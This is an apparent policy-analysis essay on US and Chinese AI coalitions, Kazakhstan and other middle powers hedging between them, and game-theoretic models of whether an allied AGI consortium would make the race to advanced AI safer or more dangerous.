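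The United States supplies Kazakhstan with the parts that are hardest to replace. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export license. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the national telecom company signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, for a $10 billion "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. People often mistakenly call this the Nvidia deal. Madiyev says the site will run 100,000 Nvidia processors, and he plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Two of the main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights published by Meta, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud from Astana.

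China's contribution is broader but less specific to AI. Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials cited in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report. Kazakhstan developed another national language model, AlemLLM, in partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) describes joint work on a scientific research platform and on models for managing water.

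According to ANKASAM's *Kazakhstan's Multi-Vector Foreign Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, the United States can put pressure on Kazakhstan by restricting its access to technology, while China can rely on how expensive it would be for Kazakhstan to unwind their existing economic ties. Washington could act faster in a crisis by refusing licenses for the Ekibastuz chips, but China's proximity to Kazakhstan is permanent.

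### The letter on choosing sides

Reuters reported on August 14, 2026 that the State Department was preparing to tell partner governments to pick a side (carried in full by The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The report cited an internal draft letter and an unnamed American official. The letter was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, and said that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter didn't mention China or WAICO, but the official said that countries "can't have it both ways".

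The 35 governments had not agreed to any such condition. The statement they signed, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, doesn't mention China or call for exclusivity, and it supports both open and closed models. Some of the governments weren't members of Pax Silica, the coalition that the letter threatened to exclude them from. Bahrain, for instance, had signed the statement but not yet joined the coalition, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

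China's foreign ministry replied that every country has the right to choose its partners, and the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicizing technology would stifle AI worldwide. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain".

The State Department had still not sent the letter by November 9, according to Alekeyev (2026) in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. But in October it told the Associated Press that a country "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives can't count as a trusted partner. This is softer than the draft letter, which objected to membership itself, so a country could presumably sign the WAICO agreement, do little with it, and remain a trusted partner.

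There is little sign that the leak changed anyone's position. Four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build their research platform. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the president of Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO, said on August 24 that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, that Chinese models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both." WAICO gained no members between mid-August and November, and Pax Silica didn't grow either. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counted 25 signatories in August, and RUSI gave the same number in late October.

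Reuters wrote that Washington hoped to deny China resources in the race to build the most sophisticated AI. Forcing Kazakhstan to choose a side would be a poor way to do this. China's main shortage is advanced chips, which Kazakhstan doesn't make, while Pax Silica wants Kazakhstan's minerals. Expelling Kazakhstan would weaken Washington's own coalition and take almost nothing from China's AGI effort. This may be why the letter has stayed a draft. Karazhanov, a commentator quoted in The Times of Central Asia, expects the two governments to negotiate because the United States has agreements to develop Kazakh mineral deposits.

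### Five other states

The United Arab Emirates, India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil each belong to only one of the coalitions, but their companies and developers use both American and Chinese technology.

| State | Coalition | Chips and cloud | Models | What Washington has asked for or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica and WAICO | Nvidia chips; Google cloud agreed | KazLLM and Sherkala, built on Meta's; AlemLLM, made with 01.AI | No substantive part in rival initiatives |
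| UAE | Pax Silica | Nvidia chips; American and local clouds | Its own Falcon; K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen | Keep Huawei out of its leading AI company and American chips away from China |
| India | Pax Silica | Mostly Nvidia chips; American clouds | American services, Indian models and some Chinese open models | Adopt American AI |
| Malaysia | WAICO | Nvidia chips; American and Chinese clouds | Both American and Chinese | Drop a national system based on Huawei chips; license requirement for advanced chips |
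| Indonesia | WAICO | Nvidia chips; American and Chinese clouds | Sahabat-AI, first built on Google's and Meta's | License requirement for advanced chips |
| Brazil | WAICO | Mainly American clouds; TikTok data center planned | Sabiá, first built on Meta's | License requirement for advanced chips |

The Emirates have given up the most to satisfy Washington. Their leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments in 2023 and 2024 to keep its access to American technology. In February 2026 it also offered a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorized. But one of the country's best-known models is built on Qwen, a Chinese open model. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the Emirates wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners. In practice they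 have accepted American terms on chips but kept their freedom to use open models, which Washington can't withhold.

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on the last day of its AI summit in February 2026, sooner than Bhandari (2026) had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*). American companies arrived with large offers. OpenAI and AMD announced partnerships with the Tata Group, and Microsoft promised about $50 billion for AI infrastructure across developing countries by 2030, according to Ratna in *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*. But India had its own quarrel with China and had banned many Chinese apps since their 2020 border clash, so its signature is weak evidence of how well American pressure works.

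Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO without giving up American chips or cloud services, and Beijing doesn't seem to have publicly asked them to give these up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that China needs to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has powerful allies. He calls the countries in between "swing countries", because the competition gives them bargaining power.

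The Commerce Department's November 2026 chip rule is harder to explain as a punishment for joining WAICO. It covers Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but not Kazakhstan. It also covers Thailand, which isn't a WAICO member, and Singapore, one of Pax Silica's original members. Keeping chips from reaching China is a sensible reason for an export control, but Singapore's inclusion shows that joining the American coalition doesn't protect a country from one.

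### The June 2026 cut-off

Washington had already treated its allies no better than other foreign countries in June 2026. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, but later lifted both restrictions, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

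There was a reasonable argument for caution, since Mythos is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said the administration was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that friendly countries didn't "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways", as The National (2026) reported. But those countries had no say in the decision, and losing a model they used to defend their networks could make them less safe.

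The EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own technology. Helberg called that idea "backward and counterproductive". Four months earlier, an American delegation in New Delhi had urged countries to reject global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Washington seems to want its partners to own data centers full of American technology, but not to develop replacements for it.

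After June, an ally had good reason to keep a second supplier. Japan first considered OpenAI, but the restriction on GPT-5.6 suggests another American company might not have been a safe alternative. Chinese open models are weaker, but Washington can't cut them off. A cautious ally could use American models for its most demanding work and keep a Chinese one ready for emergencies, which would be hedging even if the ally never joined WAICO.

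### What middle powers can do

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the right strategy for middle powers depends on how fast the best AI systems improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between those systems and cheap or open alternatives. These two variables give four scenarios.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States keeps its lead in chips, developers learn to prevent distillation, and Washington has the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Most advocates of a consortium expect this world. Tiered Access also has a large gap but slower progress, so governments have more time to bargain over who gets what. In Transform or Die, progress is fast but good models are available to almost everyone, and countries fall behind if they can't change their economies quickly enough. Adopt for Advantage has slow progress and a small gap, so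 a country gains mainly by using AI well.

Hedging is easiest when Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, because a country that loses access to American models can switch without losing much. In Chokepoint World, Chinese models are much worse, so a threat to cut off American models is far more powerful. For that scenario, the study recommends controlling something the United States needs, such as a step in making chips, and argues that such leverage would be valuable in almost every future. The Netherlands already has this leverage, and Kazakhstan has a weaker form of it through its minerals.

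Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful degree of choice. Dhanani's CSIS study, *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026), is more optimistic about poorer countries, finding that their options are growing because India, the Gulf states and China are offering more technology. Kazakhstan's Sherkala model, for example, came from a company owned by the Emirati group G42, but it is built on Meta's weights, and G42 uses American chips. A supplier outside the U.S. and China helps a country that wants a translation system or a tutoring program, but it offers less protection if Washington restricts chips.

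### When pressure to choose creates a bloc

In the example at the start of this section, a state valued its American ties at 10 and its Chinese ties at 6. If Washington made it choose, it would pick the United States, provided it expected the American ties to last. If it saw only an even chance of that, the American ties would be worth 5 and it would pick China. If American AI pulled so far ahead that access was worth 20, it would pick the United States even at those odds. Pressure is therefore most likely to shrink China's coalition in Chokepoint World. It is most likely to enlarge the coalition when Chinese models are nearly as good and American policy is erratic. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), Ian Bremmer, the president of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, approves of Pax Silica but asks whether governments should bet on Trump's policies, which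 might not last.

A government also has to believe that choosing the United States will get it better treatment than hedging would. In June, Washington cut off loyal allies along with everyone else, and in November its chip rule covered Singapore but not Kazakhstan. A government would see little reward for loyalty in those decisions. Guaranteeing members access to chips and models would probably do more than a warning letter to draw countries away from Beijing, though the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to impose controls.

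Even successful American pressure on WAICO's members could make it easier for Beijing to turn the organization into a real bloc. If Indonesia and Brazil left to keep their American chips, WAICO would lose two of the members most likely to object to any attempt to turn it against the United States, while Russia, Iran and Belarus would remain. The smaller group would have less influence, though, and no more chips than before. Cutting states off from American technology could also help Beijing. At the moment Beijing can't ask Kazakhstan to give up that technology, because Kazakhstan would lose too much. If Washington had already cut Kazakhstan off, it would no longer have that reason to refuse.

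A consortium like MacAskill's wouldn't necessarily force these countries to choose a side. A country could belong to WAICO and stay in good standing if it kept below the training limit, and none of the six is likely to train its own model above 10^27 FLOP soon. But they could rent data centers to Chinese companies that wanted to train one. If each of the 100,000 processors planned for Ekibastuz did about 10^15 useful operations a second, the site could reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. The consortium could demand that Kazakhstan turn away Chinese customers, which would push it to choose. Or it could ask for the kind of chip tracking that G42 has offered, extended to measure the size of training runs, and let Kazakhstan keep dealing with both sides.

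## Whether forming blocs would speed up the race

An allied AGI consortium would pool chips and researchers, which should widen its lead over China. It would also make Beijing more afraid of losing and might lead it to pool resources of its own. A wider lead gives the consortium more time to be careful, but a more frightened or better-equipped rival reduces that time. Whether the race becomes more dangerous depends on how large these effects are, and a simple model shows how they combine.

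### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

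A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures the team's enmity towards its rivals, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can let it win, for an average payoff of s(1 − e), or cut its own safety to just below s − D and overtake the leader, for a payoff of about s − D. The rival will let the leader win if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

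Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but they justify it in words and don't write out the rival's two payoffs. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach it as a special case of a more general model. They also calculate the rival's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's.

In this derivation, e is the rival's enmity, because the rival decides whether to overtake. If the consortium led, its safety would depend on how badly Beijing would take losing. Washington's feelings about a Chinese victory would matter in the same way only if China led.

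### What pooling does to safety

Suppose, for example, that the United States starts with a lead of 0.2 and China's enmity is 0.5. The United States can then maintain a safety level of 0.4. At that level, China gets 0.2 whether it gives way or overtakes, so it has no reason to cut corners further.

| Situation | Lead (D) | Rival's enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
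|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| The allies pool and double their lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| The rival's enmity also doubles | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| The rival pools too and restores the old gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

Pooling by the allies makes the race much safer if nothing else changes. If it also doubles China's enmity, the whole gain disappears, and if China then regains its original position in the race, everyone is worse off than before. But if China pooled without becoming more hostile, safety would only fall back to its original level of 0.4.

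A consortium makes this race safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the rival's enmity. If it doubled the lead and raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.53. If China's enmity were already 0.9, it could rise by only a ninth before reaching 1, so increasing the lead by slightly more than a ninth would be enough to make the race safer. This supports the argument that the United States has little to lose by provoking a China that already expects the worst. However, enmity can exceed 1 if a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

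Lowering enmity works as well as widening the lead. If the consortium doubled its lead and its offers to outsiders cut China's enmity to 0.4, it could choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects as one way to reduce enmity between rivals. An allied consortium would mainly reduce enmity among its members, who are mostly friendly already, and would leave out China, whose enmity matters most.

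The last row of the table probably exaggerates how much China could regain by pooling. By Parrack's estimates, if each side put all its chips into one project, the American advantage in computing power would grow from 3.5-fold to ninefold, or from about 1 year of growth in computing power to about 1.8 years. If a lead of 0.2 grew in the same proportion as those years, it would become 0.35. Safety would then be 0.35 if China's enmity doubled and 0.47 if it rose by half, compared with 0.4 at the start.

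These figures are rough, since computing power is only part of a lead and neither government could take every chip away from its current users. But they suggest that the result depends more on how much Beijing fears the consortium than on how many chips China can gather in response.

### Luck, information and timing

The model rests on strong assumptions: that the leader always wins, that a disaster hurts both teams equally, and that only the winner's precautions matter. It leaves out the theft of AI model weights, sabotage of data centers and war. It also leaves out time, so it can show how careful the winner would be but not how soon AGI would arrive.

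AGI would probably arrive sooner if each side pooled its members' resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each competitor more resources always brings AGI forward, although it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. The paper models firms, but pooling would likewise give each side's main project more resources. A consortium could still decide to go slowly, as MacAskill hopes, though his plan also calls for larger training runs.

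In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck also affects who wins. The team with the better score is only more likely to win, and a number they call decisiveness controls how much more likely. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 5 and 98% of the time if it is 20. Luck sometimes lets a less careful team win, but it also makes cutting corners less rewarding. The second effect is usually stronger, so more decisive races tend to be more dangerous.

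In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what was required. Secrecy and spending grew, and the Manhattan Project's cost reached 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. An AGI race could follow the same pattern, becoming more dangerous as developers learned what they had to do. The consortium would then find it hardest to slow down in the last stage, when its advocates most want it to do so.

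The value of winning affects enmity and is distinct from decisiveness, which affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that losing is worse when the technology gives the winner more power, even if the two countries' general relations stay the same. Advocates who say that AGI will decide the balance of power therefore give Beijing a reason to take more risks to avoid losing.

It is less clear whether the two sides should know how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Governments can't choose to be that ignorant, so the useful comparison is between a race in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which it also knows its rival's. With full information, a team that is far behind can see that cutting corners won't help, but two teams that learn they are close both have a reason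 to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full information is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability only when the race is very decisive. In one set of simulations with high enmity, full information became more dangerous above a decisiveness of about 6.

They use the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy making things worse. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Washington that it was behind in a close race, and the United States sped up its own satellite program. They chose these cases to illustrate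 the model, so the cases don't test it.

The size of the consortium's lead could determine whether its openness would calm a rival, as Belfield hopes. If the consortium were two years ahead, showing its lead might persuade Beijing that cutting corners was pointless. If it were two months ahead, the same openness could convince Beijing that one risky training run would be enough to win. Sharing safety methods would be less dangerous than sharing how capable the systems are, but safety test results often reveal both.

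A medium-sized lead may be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the weaker side learns over time and chooses whether to deploy a technology before understanding it. A side that is far behind has little reason to gamble, but one that is fairly close and highly hostile will cut corners. The shared risk can fall if that side catches up and no longer needs to cut them. A consortium that turned a narrow lead into a moderate one, while making China more hostile, could move the race into this dangerous range. It would have to widen the lead much further to persuade China to give up.

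The size of the gap also affects whether the two sides could make a deal. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a pact in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles MacAskill's offer to states that stay under the training limit. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is within a certain range. So a consortium that widened its lead could make a bargain easier or harder, depending on how large the gap was before.

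### How people behave in a simulated race

These models assume that teams calculate their interests exactly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. It paired 338 online participants, who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, a player could develop safely and move one step forward, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, but unsafe choices increased the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

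The results supported neither the researchers' prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, nor their prediction that a player's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The clearest pattern in their later, exploratory analysis was that players copied each other. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen the safe option, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option.

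Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, which is the claim in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses. The players also risked only their own points, whereas an AGI disaster could harm everyone. Strangers playing for small sums may also behave differently from governments.

If the copying result applies to governments, Beijing might react more to what the consortium did than to how far ahead it was. A consortium that visibly skipped safety tests would then do more harm than one with a larger lead that kept testing.

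### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. By racing, they mean making decisions about AI mainly to build AGI before anyone else. For much of the argument, they accept that AGI is feasible soon and that national security depends on who controls it.

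They first argue that solving the technical problem of control wouldn't remove the other dangers, which include misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Countries would need laws and agreements to deal with those dangers, and can't speed up diplomacy and public debate as easily as software development.

They also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests to detect when a system is becoming too dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it.

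Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing its payoffs. At first, each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. They cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may be hard to keep. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

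They care about the order of these payoffs more than the exact numbers, but their conclusion depends mostly on the last step. Before that step, a country gets 3 from either mutual restraint or racing alone, so racing is better unless the country is certain that its rival will hold back. The argument therefore depends on governments being able to cooperate and gain a lot from it, because the danger of racing isn't enough by itself. Supporters of a consortium could accept all of the two authors' claims about the dangers and still want to race because they doubt that China would keep an agreement.

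Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic because each country influences what the other does, so racing could draw in a rival that might otherwise have stayed out. On this point, they disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about China, which he expects to compete for AGI anyway.

### Whether a lead would buy caution

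The two-team model partly supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives time for caution, since D/e rises with D. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that he takes too much for granted. His argument requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, then to persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules, and to care about safety in the first place. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligent AI would do what people intended.

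The last objection points to a weakness in the model, in which a team spends its whole lead on precautions because winning by a wider margin gains it nothing. A real consortium could instead spend the time on better weapons, more profitable products or an even bigger lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The project tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

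A consortium might do better than the Manhattan Project if its members could stop each other. The voting rules and shutdown powers in MacAskill's plan would make the consortium more likely to use some of its lead for safety, though the founders might use these checks less as China got closer.

Sharing safety research is one way to reduce the danger without giving up a lead. Rendall and colleagues note that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A consortium could share safety methods before it had any agreement with China. One drawback is that governments may respond to a safer technology by deploying it earlier or deploying a more dangerous version, which can cancel some or all of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues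 call this risk compensation.

Some experts worry less about speed. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable, since the uncertain period before AGI is dangerous too. A shorter wait might reduce the risk of war by giving governments less time to misjudge each other, but it would also leave engineers less time to learn how to control AGI.

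### What has happened since Pax Silica

Pax Silica is much weaker than a consortium, so China's behavior since December 2025 is only a limited test of these arguments. It is also hard to tell whether the coalition has affected Chinese spending. China's third national chip fund and Alibaba's three-year investment plan both predate it. The reported five-year computing plan emerged in 2026, but rising demand for AI and American export controls could also explain that plan.

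The main sign of greater secrecy was the July 2026 discussion of limiting foreign access to Chinese models, but alarm over Anthropic's Mythos is more likely to have prompted that discussion than a supply-chain coalition. A government preparing for a secret race would probably also have stopped Moonshot's open release that November.

At least on paper, Chinese safety policy has become more cautious, the opposite of what one would expect in a race to cut corners. The main example is the September 2026 safety framework, which warns about loss of control. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing had also made its companies delay or cancel a model because of that risk.

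Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China didn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. But most of the sources they cite on China's intentions date from 2025, so those sources are better evidence of the situation before Pax Silica than of any change since.

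Building coalitions has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI. In September 2026, nine months after launching Pax Silica and two months after China founded WAICO, the United States announced an AI dialogue with Beijing. Their leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, the same month that ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration. This suggests that an American-led coalition need not end diplomacy, though the talks don't show that either side has slowed its AI development.

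China's record suggests that talks are more likely to break down over a crisis than over a rival group. Beijing held arms control talks with Washington for years while NATO existed, and suspended them over the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. An attack on a data center or a confrontation over Taiwan could disrupt AI talks in the same way. Both would be more likely in a race that each side thought it could lose.

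## Whether two blocs are more dangerous than many competitors

Several American companies and perhaps a dozen Chinese ones are trying to build more capable AI. A consortium that merged some of them would leave fewer competitors, and if Beijing merged its own labs in response, only two might remain. Political scientists have debated a similar question since the 1960s, whether war is less likely with two great powers than with several.

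### The dispute over war

Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argued that two great powers are safer than several. Each of two powers knows who threatens it and that nobody else will deal with the threat, so it watches its rival closely and responds quickly. With several powers, a government can hope that its opponents won't unite against it, as Waltz says Germany's leaders did before both world wars. He thought two powers tend to overreact to each other, while several tend to miscalculate. He considered miscalculation worse, because overreaction leads at most to unnecessary weapons and perhaps a few limited wars.

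Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, thought that several powers were safer than two. A system of n powers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. With ten relationships, a country's opponent on one issue can be its partner on another, which makes lasting hostility less likely. Each power also has less attention for any one rival. A power with one rival can give it all the attention it has for foreign dangers, while a power with four can give each a quarter on average. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a country must give another some minimum share of its attention before the two drift toward armed conflict. They expected even a system of several powers to break down eventually, but thought a tight two-sided one was much less stable.

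Waltz also thought that a dominant power could restrain its allies. In 1956 the United States opposed Britain and France's attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. Germany couldn't restrain Austria-Hungary in 1914, because losing its main ally would have left it alone. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this a chain gang, in which one ally that goes to war pulls the others in. The opposite error is passing the buck, as when some British and French leaders in the 1930s hoped that other countries would bear the burden of stopping Hitler.

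Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference between 1914 and 1939 to what leaders believed about war. Before 1914, leaders thought attack was easy, so they feared an ally might fall before help arrived. Before 1939, they thought defense was strong, so waiting seemed safe. Rushing into an ally's war and waiting for others to act are both milder problems with two great powers, which don't depend on allies for their own survival and can't leave the main rival to them.

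### What the record shows

Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, argues that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz mainly asked whether two states have most of the power, while Deutsch and Singer mainly asked whether alliances divide states into two hostile camps with few in between. Wayman's data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965 give each side some support. When power was spread out, three quarters of the wars were large, including both world wars, whereas three quarters were small when two states had more than half of the power.

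The results for alliances are less clear. In the twentieth century, the major powers fought less after their alliances loosened, but in the nineteenth century, war tended to increase after alliances loosened. Wayman calls the analysis preliminary. Another political scientist, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, counted the alliances of all states and found the opposite for the twentieth century.

Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2014), in *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System*, used trade, membership in international organizations, and democracy to measure how sharply states divided into separate communities each year from 1949 to 2000. More new violent conflicts between states tended to follow years of sharper division (the correlation was 0.69), but conflict didn't predict later division. Once they accounted for these divisions, a standard measure of how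 many camps the major powers formed added little, and shared democracy also contributed little. But their count of conflicts includes small skirmishes, so the study is weak evidence about war between great powers.

Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019), in *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict*, had mixed results with a similar method. States that spoke and voted alike at the United Nations fought each other less, but states that belonged to the same community of practical cooperation did not fight each other any less. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) supports Deutsch and Singer with a mathematical model in which states tend to side with their friends against their friends' enemies. When the world is already split into two camps, a weaker tendency to do this is enough to cause general war in the model.

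Wayman's distinction matters for a consortium because power over AI is already concentrated. The United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI computing power, most of it in the United States, so the world already has much of the advantage that Waltz saw in two dominant powers. A consortium would mainly change the alliances, by drawing countries such as Japan, South Korea and Germany more firmly to one side. The evidence is mixed, but it links this kind of division to more war. If Cranmer and colleagues are right, democracies working together would be less of a problem than trade penalties that split the world economy.

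### Whether overreaction is still the lesser evil

Waltz's argument depends on overreaction doing fairly little harm, which may not hold for AI. If Beijing had only one rival to watch, it might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence. It could then skip its own safety tests to catch up, or sabotage the consortium's data centers. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

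Two blocs are also more likely to see losing as total defeat. If five countries had advanced AI, one that fell behind could look for protection or technology from the other four. With two blocs, the loser could turn only to the winner. Fearon's argument that countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after AGI makes this less alarming, but only if leaders believe it.

With only one rival, a bloc would have the advantage of knowing whom to suspect first if someone sabotaged a data center. But its suspicion could be wrong, and a criminal group or an angry employee could then start a crisis between the two blocs. With more rivals, a government would have more reason to investigate before retaliating.

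### How the number of teams affects safety

The simplest reason to want fewer developers is that each one could make a serious mistake. Suppose each project has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten projects would have about an 18% chance of causing at least one, and two projects would have about 4%. Two projects would be as dangerous as ten only if competition raised the risk at each to almost 10%. The risks aren't actually independent, because labs use similar methods and could all make the same mistake, so merging projects would probably reduce the danger by less than these figures suggest.

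Armstrong and colleagues study how competition itself changes with the number of teams, assuming that only the winner's mistakes matter. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. If µ is 5, that difference is worth five times as much as dropping every precaution. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

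| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In this case, with enmity at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The risk is already low at that point, so this is a poor reason to keep labs apart. The real race also falls between the last two rows of the table, because anyone can test the models that labs have released but outsiders know little about unreleased ones.

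Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But their calculation holds enmity constant, and merging into two hostile blocs might increase it. If every team's capability is public and µ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 67% chance of disaster, the same as five teams with an enmity of 0.5. Doubling the enmity would therefore cancel the whole benefit of merging five teams into two.

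*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model, in which a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Its illustrative numbers start from a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race at full speed. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. As more labs join, that share shrinks and each lab has more rivals to take business from. Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down when there are more than three, but the total risk still rises with each additional lab, up to five.

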